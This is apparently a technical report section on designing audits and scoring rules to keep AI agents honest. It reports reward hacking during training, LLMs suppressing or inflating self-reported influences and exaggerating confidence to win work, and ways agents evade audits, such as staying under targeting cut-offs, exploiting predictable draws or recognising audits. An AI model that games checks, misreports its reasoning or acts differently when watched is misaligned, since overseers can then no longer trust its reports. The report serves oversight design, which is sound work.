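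The three policies were not quite equal even on average, because an audited response lost its inflated score as well as being fined. For each extra unit of rent above the tolerance, a response gained an average of 1 minus the audit rate and was fined an average of 1. The net change was −0.02, −0.05 or −0.20, depending on the policy, so the policy with the most frequent audits also gave the strongest reason to avoid rent. Wang and colleagues tried to rule this out with the condition that had audits but no fines, where the win rate rose by only 0.014. But a response in that condition still kept an average of 95% of each unit of rent. Losing the other 5% could matter more when fines have already cancelled most of the gain. Their result is good evidence against relying on rare heavy fines in training, but weaker evidence that frequent small fines deter better than rare heavy ones when the incentives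 are equal.

### Random and targeted audits in training

The targeted audits in the table checked a response whenever the cheap scorer rated it much higher than a second cheap scorer from a different model family did. Wang and colleagues had set the cut-off to catch 5% of responses, but the share rose to about 8% as the model changed. The win rate with targeted audits was 0.023 higher than with random audits at 5%, but the interval for the difference includes zero. The gain per thousand audits was about the same, at 0.0026 for targeted audits and 0.0028 for random ones. At the 20% rate, the gain was only about 0.0008 per thousand.

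There was also slight evidence that the model learned to stay just below the cut-off. Responses just below it were 3.7% more common than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% under random audits, but the interval for that difference also includes zero.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger advantage for targeting in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. They trained models with 3 and 4 billion parameters on programming and arithmetic tasks. In these tasks a response can be a *hack*, meaning that it passes a quick test without solving the problem, for instance by supplying its own test. About a quarter of responses were hacks at the start. Without audits, the share on the programming task rose to 53%. Random audits of a third of the passing responses left it at 46–56%. When audits with the same fine started with the problems where the fewest responses passed, the share fell close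 to zero within about ten training steps, with about half as many audits.

The deterrence condition may explain why their random audits failed. Their reward values give the gain from an undetected hack and the loss from a detected one, both relative to an honest failure. The table shows the resulting threshold alongside the audit rate.

| Audits, with the loss relative to the gain | Audit rate | Threshold | Hacks in the last ten steps |
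|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, equal loss | 0.33 | 0.50 | 46–56% |
| Arithmetic, equal loss | 0.28 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Arithmetic, loss 2.6 times the gain | 0.28 | 0.28 | 15% |
| Arithmetic, loss 6.1 times the gain | 0.28 | 0.14 | Under 1% |
| Programming, no loss | 1 | 1 | 1–21% |
| Programming, equal loss | 1 | 0.50 | None |

Hacking took over where the audit rate was below the threshold, persisted in most runs where the rate equaled the threshold, and nearly vanished where the rate was above it. Some rows come from a single run, so the pattern is only suggestive. It would also explain why targeting made so much less difference in Wang and colleagues' study, where the average fine already slightly exceeded the gain from extra rent.

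One common training method, however, limits the effect of a large fine. It compares the responses to one problem with each other and divides the differences by their spread, which a large fine also increases. In a group of 16 responses, the signal for a fined response therefore cannot fall below −3.75, no matter how large the fine is. If only one response is fined, the signals for the other 15 approach the same small positive value as the fine grows, even for hacks that the audit missed. When Li and colleagues added this division by the spread to the arithmetic runs with a loss of 6.1 times the gain, 19% of responses were still hacks at the end. In their targeted audits, a heavier fine also failed to make up for a low audit rate. With only 10% of passing responses checked, hacking fell to 2%, then rose to 10% by the end of the run and to 45% when training continued.

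An agent that weighs a stated fine can multiply a 2% chance by a fine of 50 before it has ever paid one, whereas training changes a model only through the fines that actually occur. Rare heavy fines may therefore work better as a stated rule than in training, if the agent does the multiplication. LLMs often don't do it unprompted. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models overwhelmingly chose the report with the highest expected payoff when the prompt listed the expected payoff of each option, but did so much less often when it only described the audit policy. A designer who relies on a stated fine should list the expected payoffs of true and false claims side by side in the trader's instructions.

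## Choosing which claims to audit

So far, the risk manager has picked trades and claims for audit at random. If it can run only a few checks, it could instead audit the claims that look most important or suspicious. Whether that works depends mainly on who controls the information used to choose them.

### Three ways to spend the same checks

Suppose the trader sends 100 trades a day and the risk manager has time to simulate 40 of them. The trader reports a risk above 90 for half of the trades and a lower risk for the other half. As before, a gain of 1 and a penalty of 2 make lying unprofitable once the detection probability reaches one third. The table shows the trader's expected gain from its best lie when the true risk is 108, assuming every audit of a lie exposes it.

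| Use of the 40 checks | Chance of an audit for reports above 90 | Chance for lower reports | Average value of the best lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.2 |
| All on reports above 90 | 0.80 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 20 at random, 20 on reports above 90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | +0.4 |
| 35 at random, 5 on reports above 90 | 0.45 | 0.35 | −0.05 |

If audits target trades reported near the limit, a trader at 108 can avoid them by reporting 70 instead of 96, so this targeting makes sense only if reports are honest. A *report-dependent* audit, whose probability changes with what the agent reports, has this weakness. The probability of a *report-independent* audit is the same whatever the agent reports. Mixing the two deters the trader only if the report-independent probability is above the threshold by itself, because the trader's best lie is one that attracts no extra checks.

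A report-independent audit can still treat trades differently. For example, the risk manager can audit large orders more often than small ones, as long as it takes the size from the firm's order system rather than from the report. Targeting also worked in Li and colleagues' training runs, where they first audited the groups of responses in which training would most reinforce an undetected hack.

### Reports of what influenced a decision

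*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* studies this problem in a setting where a model answers a question and then reports, from 0 to 1, how much each factor in the input influenced its answer. To check a factor, the verifier changes it several times and asks the question again each time. The share of trials in which the answer changes is an estimate of the factor's true influence.

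In the study's main example, a model has to say which of two candidates is more likely to be hired for a job that requires punctuality and strong qualifications. Candidate A is a 28-year-old White man with three years of experience who arrives on time. Candidate B is a 35-year-old Black woman with five years of experience who arrives five minutes late. The model answers "Candidate A".

| Factor | Reported influence | True influence |
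|---|---|---|
| Identity (race, gender, age) | 0.1 | 0 |
| Behaviour (lateness) | 0.7 | 0 |
| Context (the job's requirements) | 0.9 | 1 |
| Qualifications | 0.0 | 0 |
| Framing ("more likely to be hired") | 0.3 | 1 |

Replacing "White man" with "Asian woman" leaves the answer unchanged, so identity has no influence here. Removing the punctuality requirement changes the answer to Candidate B.

For each factor it checks, the verifier subtracts the squared difference between the report and the estimate from the model's score. The study calls this the Counterfactual Brier Score. It is a *proper scoring rule*, which means the model scores highest on average by reporting what it believes, as long as the report does not affect which factors the verifier checks. If the verifier checked all five factors, the model would lose 0.01 + 0.49 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.49 = 1 for the report above.

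### Why reporting zero pays

Checking every factor takes many calls to the model, so the verifier might check the factors that the model calls important. Under *proportional auditing*, a factor's chance of a check is proportional to its reported influence. Let *rᵢ* be the report for factor *i*, *dᵢ* the factor's true influence and *R* the sum of all the reports. If the verifier has *B* checks and makes *t* changes to each factor it checks, the model's average score is

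*U* = −Σ *B*(*rᵢ*/*R*) × [(*rᵢ* − *dᵢ*)² + *dᵢ*(1 − *dᵢ*)/*t*].

The first term in the square brackets is the loss from misreporting. The second is the loss from noise in the estimate, which applies even to truthful reports. If a factor changes the answer half of the time, three tests can only estimate that rate as 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so a truthful report of 0.5 loses 0.083 on average when the verifier checks it.

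When the report doesn't affect the checks, the model can't avoid the noise, and its best report is the truth. Under proportional auditing, it can avoid the noise by reporting zero, which is called *suppression*. If it reports zero for every factor, the verifier checks nothing and the score is zero, the highest possible.

The hiring example only partly shows this. With one check, the model's original report loses 0.25 on average, while an all-zero report loses nothing. A truthful report also loses nothing, because both influential factors change the answer every time and their estimates contain no noise. The study's conclusion that a rational agent would suppress everything here conflicts with its own formula, under which the agent would be indifferent.

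Suppression raises the average score when the influences lie between 0 and 1. Suppose context and framing each change the answer half the time, and the verifier can check one factor with three changes. The table compares the average scores.

| How the verifier chooses the factor | Truthful report | All zeros |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the reports | −0.083 | 0 |
| One tenth of the budget at random, the rest in proportion | −0.078 | −0.013 |
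| Half at random, half in proportion | −0.058 | −0.067 |
| All at random | −0.033 | −0.133 |

Adding a bonus for each reported factor that the verifier checks, in order to prevent suppression, rewards *inflation* instead. With a bonus *b*, reporting *r* for a factor with no influence earns *b* − *r*² per check, which is positive whenever *r* is below √*b*. If the bonus is 0.25, a false report of 0.3 earns 0.16 per check, while an honest zero earns nothing. In the hiring example, with the study's bonus, the best reports for identity and qualifications are about 0.39 each, so the model would claim that race and gender influenced its answer when they had not.

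### A minimum chance of a check for every factor

The study's remedy is an *audit floor*, a minimum probability of a check for every factor whatever the model reports. The verifier reserves a share *s* of its budget for random checks and assigns the rest in proportion to the reports. This takes no extra checks. With *n* factors, truth beats full suppression when

*s* > 1/(1 + *A*), where *A* = *R*Σ*dᵢ*² / (*n*Σ*dᵢvᵢ*).

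Here *vᵢ* is the noise term *dᵢ*(1 − *dᵢ*)/*t* and *R* is the sum of the true influences. In the modified hiring example, *A* is 1.2 and the verifier must reserve more than 45% of its budget. With ten changes per factor instead of three, 20% is enough. Without noise, any floor above zero is enough.

The study tested the rules by calculating which report would maximise a simulated agent's score, using influences measured on 4,000 answers from real models.

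| Audit rule | Suppressed to zero | Inflated | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 36.9% | 0% | 63.1% |
| Proportional with a bonus | 0.4% | 63.1% | 36.5% |
| Report-independent | 0% | 0% | 100% |

These are shares of all factors, including those with no influence, for which the truthful report is zero. The agent with a bonus inflated 63.1% of factors, and the agent without one reported the same share truthfully. That is probably the share of factors with no influence, in which case the agent without a bonus suppressed nearly every factor that mattered. Some of those cases may be ties, as in the original hiring example.

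Reserving 10% of the budget raised truthful reporting to about 98%. Two other proper scoring rules gave the same result, so the choice of scoring rule seems to matter much less than the choice of checks. 10% was probably enough because most measured influences were close to 0 or 1. A designer with noisier checks should calculate the threshold instead of copying this figure.

The theorem behind the floor compares the truth only with full suppression, and smaller distortions can still improve a model's score. In the modified hiring example with half of the budget reserved, a model that reports the two influential factors truthfully but adds a false 0.1 for identity scores −0.056, compared with −0.058 for a fully truthful report. The false report draws some checks away from the noisy factors, and such a small error adds very little loss. This incentive disappears only if the choice of checks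 doesn't depend on the report at all.

The floor also has to be higher when lying brings more than a better score, which is all the model gains from a false report in the factor study. A trader at 108 gains an approval by lying, so the floor has to keep the detection probability above the deterrence threshold for each claim that could hide a breach.

An audit floor can also expose misreports that nobody planned. In one of the study's questions, Helen fails the maths part of an engineering interview and John does well. Asked who is good at maths, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "John". Changing the genders changed the answer, but the model had reported zero influence for gender and full influence for behaviour, which had none. With one proportional check, the verifier would never have tested gender. A random check would test it one time in five, and a 10% floor only one time in 50, because the five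 factors share that 10% equally.

### How real models responded

The five LLMs in this study, all from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, followed the payoffs much more closely when the prompt listed them. With that list, they overwhelmingly chose suppression under proportional audits and truthful reports under report-independent audits.

In a longer test, the models received their scores after each round. Suppression was again more common under proportional audits, and the difference was clearest in the two strongest models, which played for 20 rounds. The study presents this as evidence of the direction of the difference, not as evidence that the models had settled on their best strategies.

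A designer should therefore not rely on models missing the incentive, since feedback moved them towards acting on it, and training on the same score might do so more strongly. Listing the payoffs in the prompt, as the previous section recommended, helps only if the audit rule already rewards truthful reporting. Under proportional auditing, the same list would show the model that suppression has the higher payoff.

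### Whom to audit when approval is worth lying for

*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* studies an agency that gives a resource, such as housing support, to every applicant whose score reaches a threshold. The agency knows some of each applicant's features, and the applicant reports the rest. The agency can audit a limited number of applicants, and those it catches lying lose the resource and pay a fine.

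The best policy in this setting depends on what the agency can infer from the features it knows. In the trading firm, the known features would be the order's size and type, and the reported feature would be its risk.

- If the report must be true, the agency skips the audit. An order may be so small that its risk could not exceed 100.
- If the report must be false, the agency always audits it. A trader might report 96 for an order whose risk cannot be below 110.
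- If the report may be a lie that won approval, the agency audits it with the same probability as every other such report.

Equal audit probabilities are best because every successful lie wins the same approval. If one lie were less likely to be audited, agents would use that one, and the agency could reduce their gain by moving checks to it. Skipping reports that are certain to be true frees checks for the others. With 30 checks for 100 trades, a lie is worth +0.1 on average at the payoffs above. If 40 of the trades are too small to break the limit, the agency can check each of the other 60 with probability 0.5, and a lie is worth −0.5 on average.

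When some approvals are worth more than others, the audit probability should rise with the gain. Das and colleagues set it at (*g* − *u*)/*F*, where *g* is the agent's gain from the report, *F* is its total loss if an audit finds the report false, and *u* is the average gain from lying that the designer will tolerate. If three reports bring gains of 1, 2 and 4, *F* is 5 and *u* is zero, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The audit probability depends on the report, but agents can't exploit this because reports that are audited less often also bring smaller gains.

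The auditor may have too few audits to keep agents honest. Suppose 100 agents can each make a report that pays 1 or one that pays 2, and *F* is 4. By Das and colleagues' formula, every agent claiming the higher payment is an equilibrium if there are 25 audits or fewer. The auditor then does best to use all its audits on the higher claims.

The equal-probability rule is simple, but applying it can be difficult. Deciding which reports must be true is NP-hard if any relationship between the known and reported features is allowed. If the agency can identify those reports quickly, it can also calculate the whole policy quickly. A trading firm should be able to identify them easily from a single limit on risk and the lowest and highest possible risk for each type of order.

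Choosing audits is harder when agents compete for a fixed number of places, because each agent's chance of a place depends on the other reports, and when an audit removes a liar, another agent takes the place. Finding the best audit policy is NP-hard even with four agents. Auditing all the winners with equal probability is a reasonable substitute. With *k* places, *B* audits, a gain of 1 and a fine of *c*, the most an agent can gain by lying under this policy exceeds the most it can gain under the best policy by at most 1 − (1 + *c*)*B*/*k*. For ten places and a fine of 2, this bound is 0.1 with three audits, and with four audits an agent can no longer gain by lying.

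Calculating how much incentive to lie the best policy leaves is harder still. This problem is #P-hard even with only two agents, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to problems such as those above. It is hard because each agent's chance of an audit depends on how many others look suspicious. A simulation can estimate the answer well enough in practice. The same dependence affects a trading firm with a fixed number of checks. If the firm has 30 checks and 120 suspicious trades arrive instead of 60, the probability of an audit falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the value of a lie rises from −0.5 to +0.25. A firm can avoid this by fixing the audit rate and letting the number of checks vary.

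### Keeping the draw unpredictable

All these probabilities assume that the trader cannot tell which trades the risk manager will audit. An LLM that chooses the trades itself may be predictable. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes experiments in which four models were told to choose about 1% of customer requests at random for human review. In one test, GPT-6 Sol chose 17 of 1,008 requests, a plausible number, but all 17 were among the 18 requests whose identifiers, read as numbers, fell in the lowest 1% of the possible range. A sender that knew this and could choose its identifiers could avoid review.

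In an earlier test, the other three models chose between none and four of 1,008 requests. When Ezaki and colleagues told the models not to use the identifier or any other field, none of the four chose anything. Using several LLM auditors may not help much. In a related task, groups of four GPT-6 Sol agents that saw the same identifier all made the same choice 91% of the time, compared with the 19% expected if they had chosen independently.

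The models did much better when each request included a random number. All four followed the number in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases, although only six of the numbers required a review. Using ordinary code for the random draw is safer.

The firm should publish the audit rate but keep secret which claims it will audit. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) distinguishes a public rule with a private draw from a random schedule that the auditor discloses in advance, which creates no surprise. According to *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), agents respond to the rate they expect if the true rate is hidden. A trader that expected a rate of 0.1 would value a lie at +0.7, even if a true rate of 0.4 made the lie worth −0.2.

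If the draw is secret, however, the auditor could choose its targets after seeing the reports and claim that the choice was random. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes a *sealed audit* to prevent this. The auditor draws the sample before the first case arrives and publishes a *commitment*, a code that fixes the sample without revealing it. The auditor later reveals the sample, and anyone can check it against the code.

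deVadoss proves that the failure rate in a sealed audit equals the true rate on average, provided that the system sees no sign of the audit when it acts and that somebody can still judge the outcomes later. Suppose a system fails in 10% of cases but recognises 80% of audits and avoids 90% of its failures in those. The auditor would measure a failure rate of only 2.8%. deVadoss's tests of the method used synthetic data and no LLMs.

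If a firm commits to its audit list by hashing only the list of trades, a trader can easily work out a short list. There are only 120 ways to choose three trades out of ten, so the trader could hash them all and find the match. Adding a long random string before hashing prevents this. A sample of fixed size is also risky if the trader learns the audit results during the day. Once it has seen all 30 planned audits, it can lie on every remaining trade without being audited. Deciding at random, separately for each trade, whether to audit it avoids this problem, but the number of audits then varies. With 100 trades a day and an audit probability of 0.3, the firm would run between 21 and 39 audits on about 95% of days.

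The following procedure combines these precautions and replaces the list of trades with a secret key. Ezaki and colleagues suggested a similar approach but did not test it.

1. Set the audit rates using information that the trader cannot change, such as the order size in the firm's own system. Keep the detection probability for every claim that could hide a breach above the deterrence threshold, with a margin, and publish the rates.
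2. Before trading starts, have a program that neither agent can read or change generate a long random key. Publish the key's hash.
3. Number the trades in order of arrival and log each complete proposal before the draw. From then on, the trader must not be able to edit its claims or withdraw the trade to escape an audit. If it submits nearly the same trade again, reuse the earlier draw.
4. Have the program combine the key with the trade's number to produce a value between 0 and 1, and audit the trade if the value is below the published rate. If the audit covers only some of the claims, use further values from the same key to choose them.
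5. Hide the result of the draw until the claims are final. A delay or an unusual data request can reveal an audit as clearly as a message.
6. At the end of the day, publish the key so that others can repeat the draws, and generate a new one for the next day.
7. Test the draws regularly by giving someone the past logs, without the keys, and asking them to predict which trades the program audited. The right number of audits is not enough, as GPT-6 Sol's choices showed. If the predictions beat chance by more than the published rates explain, look for the field or the timing that gives the draw away.

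## Auditing confidence reports that decide which agent is chosen

The audits described so far end in a pass or a fail. Such an audit can't check a trader's claim that it is 70% sure its hedge will hold, because one failed hedge doesn't show that the true chance was below 70%.

Agents have a reason to falsify their confidence reports when they compete on them. Suppose the firm has capital for one more trade today. Three traders each propose one, and the risk manager funds the trade with the highest reported chance of success.

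### Paying for a stated probability

Trying to reward accuracy by paying a trader the probability it gave to whatever happened encourages it to exaggerate its confidence. A trader that reports *r* would get *r* if the trade succeeds and 1 − *r* if it fails. If it believes the chance of success is 0.7, it earns 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *r*) = 0.3 + 0.4*r* on average. This is highest at *r* = 1, so the trader would claim to be certain of success.

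The *Brier score* avoids this by squaring the error. In the version here, a report earns 1 − (*r* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the trade succeeds and 0 if it fails. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, describes the Brier score as the standard proper scoring rule for yes-or-no outcomes. The table shows the scores for a trader that believes the trade has a 0.7 chance of success.

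| Report | Score if the trade succeeds | Score if it fails | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

An honest report gets the highest average score. Being off by *d* in either direction lowers the average score by *d*², so an error of 0.2 lowers it by 0.04.

### Why the score fails when confidence wins the place

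Squaring means that small exaggerations carry almost no penalty. If the firm multiplies the score by a weight *η*, the penalty for exaggerating by *d* is *ηd²*. With a weight of 1, a trader that is 0.05 short of winning the place can close the gap for a penalty of 0.0025, so it gains by exaggerating if the place is worth more than that.

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* calls this "threshold manipulation" and proves that no finite weight prevents it in every case. If the place is worth 1, the firm needs a weight of 400 to deter a trader that is 0.05 short, and 10,000 for one that is 0.01 short.

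Picking the agent with the best score after the event can also reward exaggeration. Suppose a trader believes prices will rise with probability 0.8, and its rival reports 0.9. If the trader reports 0.8, it beats the rival only if prices fall, which it believes has probability 0.2. If it reports 0.95, it wins whenever prices rise, which it believes has probability 0.8. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) proves that no competition rule without a random element makes the honest report strictly the best one.

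LLMs exaggerate their confidence when it brings them work. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) had a model play an agent that earned a fee whenever a user delegated a task to it. The model was given its true chance of success, so it could not misjudge its own ability, but it still reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. Its only incentive not to exaggerate was reputation, since a failure could lose it the next fee.

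When the model had to estimate its own accuracy on maths questions, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.096 outside the game and by 0.192 inside it. Among answers with a reported confidence of 0.9 or more, 86.8% were correct outside the game and 74.0% inside it.

A user cannot fix this just by discounting the reports. Arghal and colleagues calculated that a user that trusted the exaggerated reports lost 68% of the potential gain from delegating to an honest agent. Even for a user that knew exactly how the model exaggerated, 71% of that loss remained, because the model now gave the same report for hard and easy tasks.

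### Audited Pivot Scoring, term by term

*Strategic Calibration* proposes the Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism to give agents an incentive to report their confidence honestly, even when the reports decide which agent is chosen. An audit determines whether a proposed trade succeeded or, if the firm didn't fund it, whether it would have. When only one agent can be chosen, the payments work as follows.

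1. The firm takes back the benefit of selection. If a place is worth 1 to a trader, the chosen trader pays 1.
2. It charges the chosen trader for what its selection costs the others. This is the runner-up's reported chance of success, because the runner-up's trade would otherwise have gone ahead.
3. If an audit finds that the chosen trade succeeded, the firm pays that trader 1.
4. It pays every audited trader, chosen or not, its Brier score times *η*.

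The firm makes the last two payments only after an audit, and divides them by the audit rate *q*.

The first and fourth steps form a simpler rule called *compensated scoring*. Boutilier (2011) worked it out in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* for experts with a stake in a decision. In the paper's example, a mayor will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain is likely, and the weather forecaster gains if the mayor rents the hall. The mayor can deduct that gain from the forecaster's pay, which leaves only the reward for accuracy.

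The second and third steps add a loss for displacing a better trade. The chosen trader receives, on average, an amount equal to its own chance of success and pays an amount equal to the runner-up's reported chance, so it gains from being chosen only if its trade is the better one. The second-price auction in Albayaydh and Zhao's tests works on the same principle.

When there are several places, each trader is charged the total that the others would gain by moving up if that trader were absent. Suppose the first place counts for 1 and the second for 0.63, and the reports are 0.80, 0.75 and 0.40. Without the first trader, the second would gain 0.37 × 0.75 and the third 0.63 × 0.40, so the first trader pays about 0.53.

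### Three traders and one place

Suppose traders A, B and C believe that their trades will succeed with probabilities of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.40. The place is worth 1 and the score has a weight of 1. If all three report honestly, the risk manager funds A. The table shows what B earns on average, including the value of the place, if it honestly reports 0.75 or if it reports 0.81 to take the place from A.

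| Payment rule | B reports 0.75 | B reports 0.81 | Gain from exaggerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection benefit only | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Benefit and score | 0.8125 | 1.8089 | +0.9964 |
| Compensated scoring | 0.8125 | 0.8089 | −0.0036 |
| Audited Pivot Scoring | 0.8125 | 0.7589 | −0.0536 |

Honesty is B's best choice under both of the last two rules, but only by a very small margin under compensated scoring. Under Audited Pivot Scoring, B also pays A's reported 0.80 for a place worth only 0.75 to it on average, which adds 0.05 to the loss.

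A has no reason to understate its chance. It earns 0.80 − 0.75 + 0.84 = 0.89 on average if it reports honestly, but 0.8364 if it reports 0.74 and is not chosen.

The score is still necessary because, without it, B would earn zero from every report below 0.80 and could report 0.10 or 0.79 as easily as 0.75. The right trade would win, but the risk manager could not use the losing reports for other decisions, such as whether to fund B's trade tomorrow.

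### Why the firm divides by the audit rate

If the firm audits a quarter of the trades and pays four times as much after each audit, traders earn the same on average as if it audited every trade. The table shows that when A reports honestly and wins, its repayment cancels out the benefit of getting the place.

| What happens | Probability | A's result |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Audit, and the trade succeeds | 0.20 | +7.09 |
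| Audit, and the trade fails | 0.05 | +0.69 |

The average is 0.89, as before. Without the division, A would be charged 0.75 every time but receive its rewards only a quarter of the time. Winning would then be worth −0.34 on average and losing about +0.21, so A would understate its chance to avoid selection.

The calculation works at any audit rate above zero, as long as the rate does not depend on the report. Unlike the deterrence condition, it requires no minimum rate, because the payments grow as audits become rarer.

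### What LLM agents chose to report

*Strategic Calibration* tested these rules on 200 web-search queries. For each query, six agents (two each on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) offered documents, and the system chose the two most confident agents. The researchers fixed each agent's documents and initial confidence, then asked the same model for a final confidence under different payment rules.

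In some conditions, the model could consult a calculator that listed the average payoff of each possible report, without marking the best one or submitting anything. An agent "crossed" if its initial confidence was too low to win but its final report was high enough. The last column shows how often the system chose the same two agents, in the same order, as it would have based on initial confidence.

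| Payment rule | Calculator | Average change from initial confidence | Agents that crossed | Same choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral repeat) | No | 0.185 | 0% | – |
| Selection benefit only | No | 0.387 | 95.8% | – |
| Benefit and score | No | 0.225 | 51.6% | – |
| Benefit and score | Yes | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Compensated scoring | Yes | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited Pivot Scoring | Yes | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

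The selection benefit raised reported confidence by 0.218 compared with the neutral repeat. Adding the score cut this rise to 0.070, but half of the eligible agents still crossed the threshold, because a small exaggeration can be enough.

Under the score alone, the calculator showed the models that exaggerating would raise their payoff, and more of them exaggerated. Under the two compensated rules, it showed them that honest reporting gave the higher payoff. This fits the earlier finding that models follow an audit rule's incentives much more closely when the prompt lists the payoffs.

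The study tested both compensated rules only with a calculator, so nobody has shown that they work on LLMs without one. Simply asking a model again changed its report by 0.185 on average, so some of the improvement may come from the model choosing a number from a list instead of producing its own.

Compensated scoring led to the right choice more often than Audited Pivot Scoring, by 7 percentage points (95% interval 1.5 to 12.5). Models also picked a report with the highest listed payoff more often under compensated scoring (93.7% compared with 86.7%). Audited Pivot Scoring had fewer crossings and a slightly lower average squared error against the true outcomes (0.403 compared with 0.412).

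Those results are compatible because crossings count only agents that were selected by exaggerating their confidence. About four agents per query were eligible to cross, so a rate of 0.8% can affect only about 3% of queries, while 14.5% had the wrong choice. Most of the mistakes under Audited Pivot Scoring were therefore probably of other kinds, such as a winner understating its confidence or two winners being placed in the wrong order.

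### What an exact optimizer reported

Other results in the same study come from a program that calculated the average payoff of every allowed report and submitted the one with the highest, so they show which reports the rules reward but not what an LLM would do.

The program's reports never led to the right choice on the web-search queries with the benefit and the score. They led to the right choice 70.2% of the time without the score and 99.2% of the time with Audited Pivot Scoring. In a second test, six specialist agents diagnosed 50 database faults, and the system forwarded two diagnoses for each fault. The success rate rose from 62.7% with the benefit and the score to 90.7% with Audited Pivot Scoring.

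Better-calibrated beliefs did not prevent exaggeration. Of the three models, DeepSeek had by far the most accurate initial confidence, but with the benefit and score, the optimizer changed its reports the most, by 0.668 on average. Because the optimizer chose the reports, this doesn't mean that DeepSeek is more dishonest. The size of the change also depends on how far an agent starts from the cut-off.

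When the program could optimize exactly and the honest report was on its list, compensated scoring worked as well as Audited Pivot Scoring. But when random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 were added to the calculated payoffs, 18.6% of reports changed the choice of agents under compensated scoring, compared with 11.2% under Audited Pivot Scoring. Compensated scoring matched Audited Pivot Scoring only when its score had about eight times the weight, which multiplies the score's contribution to the variance of payments by 64.

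The larger margin therefore protects against random miscalculation, but it did not make the LLMs choose correctly more often. Their mistakes in reading a payoff list may not resemble random noise. For agents that have a calculator, the LLM results favour the simpler rule.

### The price of rare audits

Dividing by the audit rate keeps the average payment the same but makes individual payments vary more. At an audit rate of 0.1, the variance of payments was 15.4 times as high as under full auditing in the web-search test and 30.1 times as high in the database test. In more than half of the rounds, the draw selected none of the six agents for audit.

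Trader A's average result is 0.89 both with full audits and at an audit rate of 0.1, but the standard deviation rises from 0.64 to about 5.3 at the lower rate. Estimating that average to within 0.5 from A's payments would take about 7 rounds with full audits and about 450 at the lower rate. Rare, large payments are also a poor signal for training, as Wang and colleagues' experiments with rare fines suggested.

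The guarantee of honesty assumes that an agent aims only to maximize its average payoff. *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) states that scoring rules in general require the expert's utility to rise in proportion to the score. At an audit rate of 0.25, A loses 0.75 in three out of four rounds that it wins, but loses nothing in unaudited rounds that it doesn't win. If instructed to avoid losses, A might therefore understate its chance of success.

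### What the firm has to know and control

The firm must know what a place is worth to each trader. Suppose the firm takes back 1 but the place is worth 1.05 to B. By reporting 0.81, B now gains 0.0464 under compensated scoring but still loses 0.0036 under Audited Pivot Scoring. If the others are honest, a trader up to 0.22 below the winner can gain by exaggerating under compensated scoring, but only a trader up to about 0.05 below can under Audited Pivot Scoring.

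In the optimizer runs, when the true benefit differed from the assumed one by 5%, the rate of right choices fell from 100% to 46.5% under Audited Pivot Scoring and to about 15% under compensated scoring. An LLM agent's benefit is whatever its training or instructions push it to pursue, and few designers could estimate that to within 5%.

Boutilier shows that if the payer knows each benefit to within a range of width *δ*, the expert can gain at most 2*δ* by misreporting. The incentive to misreport is also greatest where two decisions are almost equally good, so a wrong choice there does little harm. For example, if B is chosen over A when its chance of success is five percentage points lower, the firm loses only those five points.

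The guarantee also assumes that agents do not collude. Suppose one operator runs both A and B. If B reports 0.40 instead of 0.75, A's charge falls by 0.35 while B's score falls by 0.35², or about 0.12, so the operator gains about 0.23. Compensated scoring avoids this problem when the firm knows the benefits exactly, because each agent's pay then depends only on its own report. It is safer if several agents may share an owner, while Audited Pivot Scoring is better for independent agents whose benefits the firm knows only roughly.

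Both rules assume the proposals are fixed. A trader that can choose what to propose may prefer a trade with a predictable result, even if that result is bad. If its trade has a 1% chance of success and it reports that chance truthfully, it earns an average score of about 0.99 for a trade that nobody should fund. Trader A, which has the best trade of the three, earns 0.89. The firm should therefore require proposals to meet a minimum standard before it scores them.

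The payments do not balance either. In the example, the firm pays out an average of about 1.46 per round after taking back the benefit. It can subtract a fixed 0.75 from each trader's payment without changing the incentives, because an honest trader's average score is never below 0.75.

### When a rejected proposal has no outcome

Both rules also score the trades that weren't funded. A trading firm can often calculate from later prices how an unfunded hedge would have done. But if three agents offer to repair a program and only one gets to try, there may be no outcome to check for the other two.

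If only the winner is scored, the score becomes an extra reward for winning. In the example, B would then earn nothing by reporting honestly, but by reporting 0.81 it would earn 0.8089 under compensated scoring and 0.7589 under Audited Pivot Scoring.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists several known remedies, including substitute outcomes measured before the decision, random selection and joint scoring of several agents. With random selection, the firm might fund the most confident trader 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. It would divide each score by the trader's chance of selection, so B's score would be multiplied by 20 when the firm funded its trade. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses this division, which keeps the average score independent of the selection probabilities. The firm must still take back the benefit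 a trader gets from being selected, and it must be willing to fund a worse trade one time in ten.

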